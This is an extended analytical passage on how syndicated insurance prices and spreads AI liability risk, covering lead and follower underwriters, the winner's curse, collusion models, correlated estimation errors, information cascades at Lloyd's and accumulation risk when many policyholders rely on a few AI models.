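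Part of that increase may be arithmetic. The midpoint of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so a participant who split the difference would charge 25% more even without disliking ambiguity. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this by subtracting the expected loss at the midpoint, but they give it as $1,125, when 1.25% of $100,000 is $1,250. Median premiums rose by at least 50%, more than splitting the difference can explain, so some aversion to ambiguity probably remains. The evidence that insurers charge more for conflict than for vagueness is weak. The overall difference wasn't statistically significant, and for fire, insurers charged less when the firms disagreed.

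Both studies report typical premiums. They show that doubt raises premiums, but only suggest that it also makes insurers' prices differ more, which would happen if some insurers add much more for doubt than others.

### Ten insurers and one price

Suppose ten insurers consider the $25 million policy, and each privately sets the lowest annual premium it would accept for the whole policy. Their minimums, in thousands of dollars, are 150, 200, 250, 300, 350, 450, 600, 800, 1,000 and 1,400. Each will take a 20% share at any price that meets its minimum, so the developer needs five of them.

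At $300,000, only four insurers sign, covering 80% of the policy. At $350,000, a fifth insurer signs and the policy is fully covered. The median of the ten insurers' minimum prices is $400,000 and the mean is $550,000. Measured as in the noise audit, the median gap between two of these minimums is 77%, wider than the 55% inside one company, as one might expect of rivals with different models and capital.

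The price doesn't show how much more the five most expensive insurers wanted. The slip would have filled at $350,000 whether each of them had wanted $360,000 or $10 million, so someone who reads the finished slip can't tell whether the rest of the market nearly agreed with the price or thought it absurd. The five who signed don't agree with one another either. The cheapest would have taken $30,000 for its share and gets $70,000, while the fifth gets exactly its minimum.

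The example optimistically assumes that every insurer settles on its own price before seeing anyone else's. Followers often see the lead's price first. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony says that when a boss gives an estimate before the rest of a meeting has spoken, the others move towards it and hold back the full extent of their disagreement. A follower that would have asked for $600,000 on its own might lower its price to $350,000 after a respected lead has signed. It would then contribute capital to the policy but very little information.

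### The winner's curse

When several bidders estimate the same uncertain value, the winner tends to be the one whose error most favours the seller. Economists call this the winner's curse. In insurance, the company that most underestimates a risk offers the lowest price and gets the business. If the right premium for the $25 million policy is the mean, $550,000, the five insurers, who are on the policy because their estimates were low, together collect $200,000 a year too little.

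Sharing a policy weakens the winner's curse. If one insurer takes the whole policy, the most optimistic of the ten can win it, but if five insurers must sign the slip, the price has to be high enough for the fifth most optimistic to accept. The table shows the lowest workable price in the example for each share size.

| Share each insurer will take | Insurers needed | Lowest price that fills the slip |
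|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | $150,000 |
| 50% | 2 | $200,000 |
| 25% | 4 | $300,000 |
| 20% | 5 | $350,000 |
| 12.5% | 8 | $800,000 |
| 10% | 10 | $1,400,000 |

The curse also depends on how many insurers the broker can approach. Suppose the right premium is $400,000 and the insurers' errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $100,000. The lowest of ten estimates would average about $246,000, while the fifth lowest would average about $388,000, only $12,000 too low. If the broker could approach twenty insurers and still needed only five, the fifth lowest would average about $325,000. The curse is therefore worst when capital is plentiful and the buyer needs only a small part of the market.

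The ten premiums in the example don't follow a bell curve, because a few are very high. Whether $350,000 is badly wrong depends on why those few are so high. If insurers are as likely to double the right figure as to halve it, the median is the better guide and the policy is only slightly underpriced. If the insurer that wanted $1.4 million has correctly spotted the risk of a rare disaster, even the mean is too low. Kahneman expects that averaging a dozen underwriters' separate estimates would remove most of the noise, but the price on a slip is the one that enough insurers will accept, not an average of their estimates.

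A low price can also be right. The five cheapest insurers may have tested the developer's system, while the five most expensive charged more because they knew less about it. In that case the higher quotes added no useful information, and $350,000 may be more than the risk warrants. Insurers that charge less because their capital costs less also avoid the winner's curse, since their advantage is real. The price would be the same in all of these cases.

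### When the optimists do not set the price

$350,000 is the lowest price that works, but the developer may not find it. Suppose its broker asks only three potential leads for quotes, and their minimums are $600,000, $800,000 and $1 million. The developer picks the cheapest. At $600,000, seven insurers want a share, the slip reaches 140%, and the broker signs each of them down from 20% to about 14.3%. The price is above the mean of all ten views. A good broker would take the large number of followers as a hint that the lead's price was high, and might look for another lead next year.

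A lead can also quote more than its own minimum. The insurer that would accept $300,000 has no reason to quote that if it thinks $500,000 will fill the slip, and six insurers would sign at $500,000. So even the lead's view of the risk is hard to infer from the price, which also depends on what the lead thinks followers and the buyer will accept.

Scarce capital changes the result more than either of these. If the three cheapest insurers have already taken on as much AI risk as they want, the next five have to fill the slip, and the lowest price that fills it rises from $350,000 to $800,000. With 10% shares and all ten insurers available, all ten have to sign, so the price must be high enough for the most pessimistic of them. The cheaper insurers' views then have no effect on the price, and the developer pays far more than most of the market thinks necessary.

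When a buyer wants a very large limit, the last insurer whose capital it needs has most of the power over the price. Frontier developers are probably in this position, since they need more cover than insurers readily offer. The usual worry that syndication lets optimistic insurers set the price applies better to a small AI company that wants $5 million of cover.

### Where the dissent survives

Some of the disagreement remains visible. The broker knows which insurers refused and may know what price would have changed their minds. An insurer that thinks the price is barely adequate can write a 5% line instead of a 20% one. Others can't easily interpret a small line, because the insurer might instead be short of capital, and signing down changes the lines again before the slip is final.

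An insurer can also move to another layer. The $25 million policy could be split into a first layer of $5 million and a second of $20 million. The insurer that wanted $800,000 for the whole policy might want $700,000 for the first layer, because it expects frequent small claims, and only $100,000 for the second. It would refuse the whole policy at $350,000 but might take a share of the second layer. Each layer would have its own price and signatures, so a reader could see that some insurers feared small claims more than large ones.

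Exclusions are harder to interpret. Suppose the insurer that wanted $1 million was mostly worried about copyright suits and would accept $300,000 if they were excluded. If the policy excludes copyright for every insurer, that insurer can sign at $350,000 alongside one that never worried about copyright, and the insurers appear to agree more than before because the policy covers less. If the exclusion applies only to this insurer's 20%, the other four still cover copyright, and the developer would have to pay $2 million of a $10 million copyright loss.

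Disagreement shows most directly when each insurer charges its own price for its share, which the trade calls vertical marketing. If the five cheapest insurers each received their own minimum for a 20% share, the developer would pay $250,000 in total, instead of $350,000 at a single price. If every insurer would take only 10%, the total would be $550,000 instead of $1.4 million. These are best cases for the buyer, because the cheap insurers would soon learn to ask for more. They still show how much more the buyer may pay when every insurer receives the price that the most expensive necessary insurer demands.

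### The European Commission's inquiry

Competition officials became interested for much the same reason. In June 2005 the European Commission opened an inquiry into business insurance, and it published its conclusions as *Sector Inquiry under Article 17 of Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2007). The inquiry had started from the "best terms and conditions" clause, which entitles an insurer to terms at least as good as those of any other insurer on the policy. Suppose four insurers have agreed to cover 80% of the developer's policy at a rate of $300,000 for the whole policy, and the last 20% is available only at a rate of $350,000. The developer pays $310,000 without the clause and $350,000 with it, because the clause entitles the first four insurers to the higher rate as well.

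The investigators then found that the clause hardly mattered, because usual market practice almost always led to "a de facto alignment of premiums" with or without it. The European Commission provisionally thought that alignment might break the EU's ban on restrictive agreements if it resulted from an agreement between insurers, and said that nobody had yet persuaded it that the practice was indispensable. It didn't rule that any insurer had broken the law. It was less worried about brokers revealing the lead's price to followers, or about insurers using the same wording. It also accepted that sharing large risks probably gives buyers more capacity and lower prices, and it urged buyers to consider placements without a harmonised premium.

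The London market objected strongly. According to Pinsent Masons (2008), a law firm, insurers complained that the Commission had published its criticism without consulting them. The Commission had held a public hearing and a consultation on its interim report, but that report had concentrated on the clauses and the final one went further, so the complaint had some basis.

A fuller defence appeared in a study that the accountants Ernst & Young carried out for the Commission in 2013, summarised in the law firm HFW's *European Commission study repeats competition concerns on pools and line slips* (2013). The study found that followers' prices still typically matched the lead's, but found no anti-competitive agreements to align them. Insurers and brokers said that the real competition happens earlier, when several potential leads bid for the business. By the time the lead has won, they said,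 the price is already so low that negotiating with each follower would cost more than it saved. European brokers had also adopted principles that protect a buyer's right to negotiate individual premiums and forbid "best terms" clauses, which had become rare.

This defence is reasonable for a busy market, although much of it rests on the study's accounts from people in that market. In the ten-insurer example, competition among leads pushes the price down towards $350,000. But separate prices could save the developer $100,000 on that slip and $850,000 when capital is scarce, so the claim that followers have no further discount to offer depends on plentiful capital. The people who made that claim stressed that capacity was high and that buyers had strong bargaining power. Neither is true for a frontier developer that struggles to find three leads.

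HFW also reports that people in the market thought pools, which are standing arrangements among insurers, were often better suited than ordinary shared policies to new risks that are hard to assess. AI liability is such a risk. The study was more critical of pools, though, because a number of them had not properly checked whether they complied with competition law.

### Could sharing make collusion easier?

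Insurers can keep prices high without a written agreement if each can punish a rival that cuts its price. *Collusion in Markets with Syndication* (Hatfield, Kominers and colleagues, 2017) shows how this could work when the winner of a contract needs its competitors' help to carry it out. The paper examines the sale of companies' shares to the public, where American investment banks mostly charged 7% on medium-sized offerings even though many banks competed for the work.

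In the model, firms quote prices, the buyer chooses one, and the winner then invites the others to share the job. Doing the whole job alone is expensive, so if a firm wins by undercutting the agreed price, the others can make it lose money on the contract by refusing to join. Firms that refuse give up the fee they were offered, so the colluding firms have to reward refusal with higher profits later. If any firm does join the price-cutter, the arrangement collapses and all the firms lose their future profits.

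This reverses the usual expectation that more competitors mean lower prices. In the paper's numerical illustration, the shared job costs 1, the buyer will pay at most 25, and a firm that works alone in a market of *n* equal firms has a cost of *n*. For more than four firms, the highest price they can sustain is (*n*² − 4)/(*n* − 4), capped at 25. Four firms can hold the price at 25 by the ordinary threat of a future price war. With eight, that threat is weaker and the highest price falls to 15. With twenty, it rises back to 24.75, because each firm is so small that working alone would be far more expensive than sharing the job. *Not from Concentrate* (Barry, Hatfield and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument to other industries in which rivals depend on each other, and concludes that breaking such industries into smaller firms may not prevent collusion.

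The model depends on the lead needing followers, and this is true of large insurance policies. No insurer wants $100 million of AI liability alone, so a lead that quotes a low price still needs others to join. Other features of the model fit insurance less well. In the model, everyone sees who refused to join, but a slip records only the insurers who signed. Insurance also has a broker between the lead and the followers, who has good reason to look for an insurer willing to join when others refuse. Even the evidence from share offerings is disputed, since some economists think the 7% fee is simply an efficient contract.

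Honest disagreement would also make collusion harder to detect. In the ten-insurer example, five insurers refuse to follow at $350,000 because they think the price is too low, but they would also refuse if they wanted to punish the lead for setting a low price. Economists sometimes look for collusion by searching for prices that vary too little, a method Abrantes-Metz (2018) discusses in *Comments* in connection with the share-offering model. One price on one slip wouldn't be suspicious by that test, because the market works that way. It would be more worrying if insurers charged the same rate to AI companies with very different products and safeguards, although insurers that had all bought the same pricing model might do that too.

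## When joint underwriting makes an estimate more accurate

A very large limit needs many insurers, whether or not they price it well. But supporters of syndication can also argue that several underwriters will judge a risk better than one. That argument depends on four claims:

1. The underwriters have different information about the risk.
2. They form their judgements independently.
3. The price combines those judgements.
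4. The market finds its mistakes and corrects them over time.

If all four were true of AI liability, a buyer could reasonably trust the price on a shared policy more than any single insurer's quote. None is obviously false, but each is less certain for AI than for the kinds of insurance Lloyd's underwriters know best.

### What averaging removes

Suppose ten underwriters each estimate the expected annual loss on a developer's policy, and each is typically wrong by about $200,000. Some guess too high and others too low, so in an average their errors partly cancel. How much they cancel depends on how similar the errors are. Call the variance of each underwriter's error *s*², the correlation between any two underwriters' errors *r*, and the number of underwriters *n*. The variance of the average is then

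*s*² [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

The second term shrinks as more underwriters join, but the first does not. If the errors are independent, *r* is zero and the standard error (the typical size of the average's error) falls to 0.32*s*, or $63,000. If *r* is 0.6, it falls only to 0.80*s*, or $160,000, which makes the average of the ten estimates less accurate than the average of two independent ones. The table gives the standard error as a multiple of *s*.

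| Underwriters | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.95 |

The 0.6 is illustrative rather than measured, but underwriters of AI liability could easily make similar mistakes because they read the same application form, follow the same lawsuits and see the same published test scores. Some may also buy the same catastrophe model.

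Correlated errors also make a group look more accurate than it is. When *r* is 0.6, the standard deviation among the ten estimates is only about $126,000, because the shared part of the error shifts them all by the same amount. Someone who assumed the errors were independent would divide by the square root of ten and get a standard error of $40,000 for the average. The actual standard error is four times as large, at $160,000.

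All this assumes that the underwriters are right on average. If they have all overlooked the same danger, averaging their estimates does not correct the mistake. Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, writes the expected squared error of a group's average as the square of its common bias plus the variance above. If the ten underwriters tend to be $150,000 too low, the typical error of their average is $163,000 when their individual errors are otherwise independent, and $219,000 when *r* is 0.6. Even the average of an unlimited number of independent underwriters would be $150,000 too low.

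People often cite Page's diversity prediction theorem to argue for consulting a group. Under the theorem, the squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the diversity of their estimates. Diversity here means the estimates' average squared distance from the group's average. If the right figure is $500,000 and two underwriters estimate $300,000 and $600,000, their average is $450,000. In thousands of dollars, the squared error of that average is 2,500. The individual squared errors are 40,000 and 10,000, which average 25,000. Each estimate is 150 from the group's average, so the diversity is 22,500. Subtracting this from 25,000 gives 2,500, the squared error of the group's average.

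The theorem is true of any set of numbers, so the squared error of the average is never larger than the average squared error of the individual estimates. But more disagreement does not always improve the average. If the second underwriter had said $900,000, the diversity would have quadrupled to 90,000, yet the average would have been wrong by $100,000 instead of $50,000. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises the use of this theorem and a related one about problem-solving groups, and argues that ability matters much more than diversity under realistic assumptions. An extra underwriter is useful if its mistakes are different from the others' and not too large.

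In the ten-insurer example, the price on the slip was the fifth-lowest minimum, and in general a slip's price is not an average. Several underwriters can still influence it, because potential leads compete and followers can refuse. The price is a better guide to the risk if followers work out their own figures before they see the lead's.

### How copying spreads a mistake

Suppose underwriters decide one after another whether a lead's price is adequate. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and each can see what the earlier ones decided. If the first two accept, a third with unfavourable evidence has two favourable signs against one unfavourable, so it accepts too. Every later underwriter also accepts, whatever its own evidence suggests. Economists call this an information cascade.

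Each underwriter in a cascade behaves sensibly, but the group leaves most of its members' knowledge unused. If underwriters follow their own evidence whenever the signs are evenly balanced, the group reaches the wrong answer about 16% of the time, however many insurers join. A majority vote among eleven underwriters would be wrong only 8% of the time if they voted before seeing one another's decisions.

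In practice, followers can reveal more than a yes or a no, for instance by writing a large or a small line, so a pure cascade is an extreme case. But a follower who sees two respected names on a slip may not know that five other underwriters turned the price down. *A normative theory of luck* gives two reasons why people set aside their own beliefs and follow others: they think others know more, or they feel uncomfortable going against the crowd.

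Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested a milder form of influence in 2011. Participants answered numerical questions and could revise their answers over several rounds. Some saw no information about other people's answers, some saw the average, and some saw every answer. According to *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), when people could see the average or the individual answers, their answers became less diverse and the group moved further from the truth.

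*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) describes the same result more cautiously, as no improvement over independent groups, and calls even that surprising. Rowe, Wright and McColl had found in 2005 that people who received statistics or arguments from others became more accurate than people who received no feedback. But in the Lorenz experiment people came to agree more without becoming more accurate, and *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* warns that a group whose members start out biased can feel that it has reached agreement when the agreed figure is far from the truth. A developer could likewise be wrongly reassured about a price because twenty insurers have agreed to it.

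### What followers do at Lloyd's

How much this matters for syndication depends on whether followers judge risks for themselves. The Lloyd's Market Association published a study of leads and followers in February 2026. The consultants Oxbow Partners interviewed 41 people for it between October and December 2025, including 23 from insurers and 15 from brokers. They also received survey responses from 49 insurers and 11 brokers, so the survey results mostly reflect insurers' opinions of themselves.

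The association sorts insurers into six types, and an insurer can be a different type on different policies. The last column of the table is inferred from the association's descriptions, not measured.

| Type | What the insurer does | How far its view of a risk is likely to affect the price |
|---|---|---|
| Full-service lead | Shapes the cover, price and terms across a whole class of business | A lot |
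| Niche lead | Does the same within a narrow speciality | A lot, within that speciality |
| Capacity lead | Heads the slip but mainly supplies capital | A little |
| Portfolio lead follower | Leads broker facilities and similar arrangements, and attracts other followers to them | A little, on any one policy |
| Influential follower | Could have led the policy, and may get its terms changed | Somewhat, if the influence is real |
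| Capacity follower | Supplies capital that the broker could get elsewhere | Hardly at all |

Respondents claimed to lead 43% of their business, to be influential followers on 25%, and to be capacity followers on another 25%. The association doubts the first two figures but gives no corrected ones. The 43% also seems too high because, if leads typically keep 15% or 20% of a slip, their shares can't add up to 43% of the premium on shared policies. Policies with only one insurer might explain part of the gap, as might slips on which Lloyd's and the company market each have a lead.

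Capacity followers may do only light underwriting when they trust the insurers at the top of the slip. Most insurers choose which leads to trust by reputation and market gossip, and only a few use structured criteria such as past results. The association distinguishes "silent" followers, who assess the risk but accept the lead's terms, from "blind" followers, who don't assess it at all. A silent follower still contributes something if it is willing to decline the risk.

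All the interviewees rejected blind following. Yet many survey respondents said they would be willing to delegate underwriting and even pricing to the lead, which the association says regulation makes very difficult. It seems some followers would do less of their own assessment if regulators let them.

Followers can already program software to take shares of policies that high-performing leads have signed, with little human attention to each one. Some chief underwriting officers expect to write all their capacity-follower business digitally or by algorithm, and Insurance Day's *The rise of the lead follower at Lloyd's* says it is easy to imagine following becoming completely automated. Such software could be a very good way to judge leads, perhaps better than market gossip. But if it selects policies only by who has signed them, it adds no information about an AI developer beyond what the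 lead already has.

The number of lead underwriters may fall too. In the survey, 42% of respondents expected fewer leads at Lloyd's within two or three years, and 65% expected fewer within five to ten. Many of them cited the rising cost of the expertise a lead needs. These are forecasts, but the number of syndicates at Lloyd's has already fallen from about 430 in 1980 to just over 100.

Automated following reduces accuracy only slightly when insurers' errors are highly correlated. Suppose ten insurers would once have judged a developer's risk separately, and six of them now follow by algorithm. Let *s* be the standard deviation of a single insurer's error. If the errors of all ten were independent, relying on the remaining four would raise the standard error of the average from 0.32*s* to 0.50*s*. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, it would rise only from 0.80*s* to 0.84*s*, because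 the other six estimates would have added little new information.

### When it is better to follow an expert

Lloyd's underwriters have long argued that following makes sense because someone in the market usually knows the risk well. In 1810, when Parliament was investigating marine insurance, the broker James Barnes said that there were always underwriters at Lloyd's who understood a given kind of risk, and that others followed the ones whose judgement they trusted.

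The mathematics can support Barnes. Suppose one expert's estimate has a standard error of $100,000, and nine other underwriters' estimates each have a standard error of $400,000. If all ten errors are independent, a simple average has a standard error of about $120,000, so the followers would do better to copy the expert than to use that average. The best weights, 64% for the expert and 4% for each of the others, reduce the standard error to $80,000. But if the nine others' errors have a correlation of 0.6 with one another, even the best weights only reduce it to about $95,000, and the followers' opinions are hardly worth the cost of collecting them.

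Following one person can help even when that person is no expert. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) models a group whose final estimate gives extra weight to one randomly chosen member. When most estimates are moderate but a few are enormous, those few pull a simple average far from the truth. Giving one member extra weight then usually helps, because that member is unlikely to have made one of the enormous estimates. Almaatouq and colleagues also reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and 54 estimation tasks. Discussion tended to make groups more accurate in tasks where a few people gave extreme answers, as happened in most tasks, and less accurate where the answers were closer to a bell curve.

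This is a serious defence of the lead-and-follow system, because quotes for AI liability probably include a few extreme ones from insurers that charge heavily for uncertainty. But taking the median quote would also limit the effect of extreme ones, without anyone copying a lead. Almaatouq and colleagues also mostly measure how often the more centralised group comes closer to the truth, while an insurer has to worry about how large its worst mistakes are. In their simulations, centralised influence does worse when the estimates are close together and generally too low, as they would be if the underwriters had all missed the same AI danger.

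Barnes's argument also holds only if followers can recognise an expert. An eighteenth-century underwriter could learn over the years which other underwriters chose ships that came home. AI liability underwriters have had few claims to judge one another by, so a lead's reputation may come from success in cyber insurance or simply from confidence.

### What underwriters know about a developer

Underwriters can pool only the information they have. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, an article in Insurance Thought Leadership by Joerg Proeve, who advises insurers on emerging risks, describes the evidence that specialists in AI cover use. Munich Re has sold guarantees of AI models' performance since 2018. Armilla has evaluated more than 500 AI systems, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company runs thousands of simulated attacks on a system before insuring it, and Testudo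 uses records of lawsuits. Most technology companies instead buy ordinary professional cover with an AI endorsement, which insurers price on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, as they would for payroll software.

The case for syndication depends on underwriters having different information, and the specialists do. An underwriter who has tried to break a model and one who has studied every chatbot lawsuit should make different mistakes, so they might price a policy more accurately together than separately. But at present they mostly sell different policies covering different risks, so an average of their prices would not mean much.

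Proeve has not seen anyone show publicly how to turn a test result into a price. An insurer would have to link, for example, the rate at which a model invents facts to the number of claims, then to their cost, and then to losses across its portfolio. That rate changes with the test, the version of the model and the business that uses it. An insurer that tests the models it insures is also not an independent source of evidence about them. Some insurers would rather not look for weaknesses at all. Proeve, who has worked at a cyber insurance agency, says that an insurer that finds a weakness in a client's network and does nothing about it could face a claim itself.

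The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re made a similar complaint in June 2026. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports the broker's view that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, show what a model can do under controlled conditions but not how or how often it fails in use. Developers also shape their models around the benchmarks, which can inflate the scores. If ten underwriters rely on the same inflated score, they will all make the same mistake, and averaging their estimates can't remove it.

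Gallagher Re's main example was Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released only to vetted partners because it can find and exploit software flaws. Pocock, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, calls restricted release a fourth category of frontier model, alongside open-source, open-weight and fully proprietary ones. Global Reinsurance notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos and published its findings, but Gallagher Re wants other independent evaluators to have access. Pocock warns that without this access, insurers will charge for their uncertainty instead of the actual risk, and may treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety.

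Pocock goes a bit too far in saying that insurers can't "meaningfully" price a model that nobody can independently evaluate. The price of liability cover also depends on who uses the model, what for, and what the courts will award. But cover gets expensive when insurers charge for uncertainty. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05–0.5% of the policy's limit. For catastrophic AI risks, Trout's conversations with insurers suggested 6–10%, and only for limits up to a few hundred million dollars. A 10% premium would match expected claims only if the developer used up its whole limit about once a decade. Insurers probably don't expect that, so much of the premium would compensate them for uncertainty and for the capital they have to hold.

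### Can a crude price be good enough?

Cyber insurance is the closest thing to a test of whether insurers can learn to price one company's technology. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) are pessimistic. Cyber insurers lacked data because companies had no duty to report most attacks. They relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details, such as whether a company had set up its encryption properly, and brokers and clients discouraged more intrusive checks. So insurers mostly set premiums by revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security often paid no less. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same or worse for generative AI, where experts don't agree on which safeguards work.

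Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives the most direct reply. Trout was working for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company when the reply appeared, but had finished the research before joining, and the company did not fund it. Trout accepts that AI changes quickly and is hard to assess, but points out that insurers can test a live AI system cheaply, which they could never do with a nuclear reactor. Cyber insurers have also begun to scan policyholders' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire. And an insurer that can't measure the effect of a safeguard can still make it a condition of cover. Cyber insurers now often require multi-factor authentication, and AI insurers could require protection against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions make a model misbehave.

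A condition of cover can reduce the information an insurer needs. If every policyholder must have a safeguard, the underwriter doesn't have to guess which ones have it, but somebody still has to check. Proeve recalls that cyber applicants used to say they had multi-factor authentication when, about half the time, they hadn't deployed it properly. Insurers only began to verify these answers after a wave of ransomware claims. Proeve also doubts that scanning from outside will work as well for AI, because an outsider can't see what data an AI agent uses or which payments it can approve.

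Trout also argues that prices need only be right in aggregate. Cyber insurance is profitable even though its premiums depend on crude measures such as company size, and those premiums still rise as a company does more of the risky activity. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) accepts that crude measures may be enough to keep insurers solvent, but argues that they give companies little reason to become safer. The two sides are therefore fairly close on the accuracy of prices, since both allow that insurers may be able to price a whole class of companies before they can tell a careful one from a careless one.

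That is reassuring for cover sold to thousands of businesses that use AI, but much less so for cover sold to frontier developers. Suppose two developers have the same revenue, but one has expected annual losses of $1 million and the other $3 million. An insurer that looks only at revenue charges each of them $2 million before loadings, so its total premiums match the total expected losses. If the safer developer finds this too expensive and insures itself, the insurer collects $2 million to cover expected losses of $3 million. A few such departures make little difference among thousands of policyholders, but there are so few frontier developers that a single departure could leave total premiums too low to cover expected losses.

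Trout's best evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster comes from nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor years, while the latest government report estimated once in 20,000. Trout judges that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. This is impressive, but serious accidents are too rare to check either figure more than roughly, and the comparison doesn't show that sharing the risk made the insurers more accurate. Trout also finds that insurers do quite well with dangers they have recognised but can't measure, and fail "ruinously" with dangers they haven't thought of. Adding more underwriters helps with an unrecognised danger only if one of them notices it and the others listen.

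### How quickly a shared price improves

Cyber insurers corrected their prices only after heavy losses. Ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, which Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers had not anticipated, and many policyholders' premiums doubled or tripled. Insurers could react within a year or two because there were so many claims. They learned less about prevention, partly because the lawyers who oversee investigations sometimes don't want a record of which safeguards were in place, in case it helps someone sue the policyholder.

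Insurers will learn much more slowly about rare disasters. Suppose they think it equally likely that a developer has a 1% or a 4% chance of a catastrophic claim each year. After ten years without a claim, the probability that the lower figure is right has risen only from 50% to 58%. If the insurers priced for 1% and the true figure was 4%, they would have had excellent results over those ten years while charging a quarter of what they should.

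Syndication speeds up learning by letting each insurer take small shares of several developers' policies and see the claims on all of them. Twenty insurers sharing only that developer's policy would learn no faster than one, because they would all have seen the same ten years without a claim. If five similar developers each went ten years without a claim, and their risks were independent, the probability that the lower figure is correct would rise to 82%. But that calculation assumes that the risk stays the same for ten years, and developers replace their models far more often than that.

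## Why dividing correlated AI losses does not remove them

An insurer that takes small shares of many policies also protects itself from ruin, provided the policies don't all produce claims at once. AI policies might do so, because thousands of businesses run the same few models. Insurers call this accumulation risk. Kalinich, whose firm Aon is OpenAI's broker, told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses", according to CSIS.

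### Dividing, pooling and diversifying

The insurers on a slip divide a loss by each paying a share of it. Each share is easier to bear, but together the insurers still pay the full amount.

Pooling means putting many possible losses into one portfolio, so that the premiums on all of them pay for the ones that occur. Diversifying means combining losses that have different causes, which makes the portfolio's total losses more predictable. CSIS describes a pool of policies that all produce claims together as "one large insured rather than a thousand small ones". Such a pool is not diversified, no matter how many policies it contains or how many insurers share it.

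An insurer that trades one whole policy for a thirtieth of each of thirty policies has divided and pooled its risk, but it has diversified only to the extent that the claims would have separate causes.

### Three hundred policies on three models

Suppose insurers sell liability policies with $10 million limits to 300 businesses that use AI. Each policy has a 1% annual chance of a claim for the full amount, so the expected total is three claims, or $30 million, a year. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation of the total is $10 million × √(300 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $17 million.

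Now suppose that each policy depends on one of three AI models, with 100 policies per model, and that claims arise only when a model fails. Each model has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the other two, and a failure causes a full claim on all 100 of its policies. Each policy still has a 1% chance of a claim, but one failure costs $1 billion.

| | Independent claims | Three models |
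|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly total | $30 million | $30 million |
| Standard deviation | $17 million | $172 million |
| Chance of a year without claims | 5% | 97% |
| Chance of a total above $100 million | 0.03% | 3% |

Insurers could easily miss the difference for a long time. With three models, there is a 74% chance of ten years without a claim.

A weak correlation still matters. If *r* is the correlation between claims on any two policies that use the same model, the variance of the total is 1 + 99*r* times what it would be if claims were independent. A correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from $17 million to $57 million. Even a correlation of 0.01, which nobody could detect in a short claims record, raises it to $24 million.

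Correlation also makes the policies more expensive, because insurers need more capital. To pay ten independent claims, they need $70 million on top of the $30 million that covers expected losses. If investors want 8% a year on that extra capital, it adds about $19,000 to each premium. To pay for one model's failure, insurers need $970 million on top of the $30 million, which adds about $259,000. Before running costs, the premium rises from about $119,000 to $359,000, although the expected loss on each policy is still $100,000. The insurers' chance of running out of money is about the same in both cases, at 1 in 3,800 with independent claims and 1 in 3,400 with correlated ones. Bringing in more insurers doesn't reduce the total capital needed.

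### Thirty insurers, specialised or sharing

Thirty insurers could hold these 300 policies in two ways. If they specialise, each holds ten whole policies whose holders all use the same model. If they share, each holds a thirtieth of every policy. Either way, each insurer's expected loss is $1 million a year and the most it could owe is $100 million.

The table shows what happens when one model fails, ignoring premiums.

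| | Specialised | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers that owe money | 10 | 30 |
| Amount each of them owes | $100 million | $33.3 million |
| With $50 million of capital each: insurers ruined | 10 | 0 |
| With $50 million of capital each: claimants receive | $500 million | $1 billion |
| With $25 million of capital each: insurers ruined | 10 | 30 |
| With $25 million of capital each: claimants receive | $250 million | $750 million |

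If each insurer has $50 million of capital, sharing is clearly better. A sharing insurer is ruined only if two models fail in the same year, so its yearly chance of ruin is about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a specialised insurer. This diversification is across three models, not 300 policies, so cutting the policies into thinner slices would not improve it.

If each insurer has $25 million in capital, sharing reduces the standard deviation of its yearly loss from about $10 million to $6 million, yet raises its chance of ruin from 1% to almost 3%, because the failure of any one of the three models is enough to ruin it. When a model fails, claimants still recover three times as much as under specialisation, because they can draw on the capital of all thirty insurers. Under specialisation, the twenty insurers on the other two models owe nothing and keep their combined $500 million.

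That $500 million matters the following year, when the 200 businesses that use the other two models still need insurance. Under sharing, all their insurers are insolvent. At Lloyd's, the Central Fund could pay some of the shortfall, but all thirty insurers would need it at the same time. Trout and colleagues note that when the market for terrorism insurance collapsed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, major construction projects halted and airlines stopped flying until governments stepped in. An AI failure that bankrupted every insurer at once might similarly harm businesses that had never used the faulty model.

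### Safer insurers in a less safe market

*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale et al., 2011) studies the same conflict in model banking systems. A bank that diversifies lowers its own chance of failure, but if many banks diversify in similar ways, the chance that many fail together can rise. The harm to the economy tends to grow faster than the number of failures. In the insurance example where each insurer has $50 million of capital, sharing makes every insurer safer, but the chance that all thirty fail in the same year rises from 1 in a million to about 1 in 3,400.

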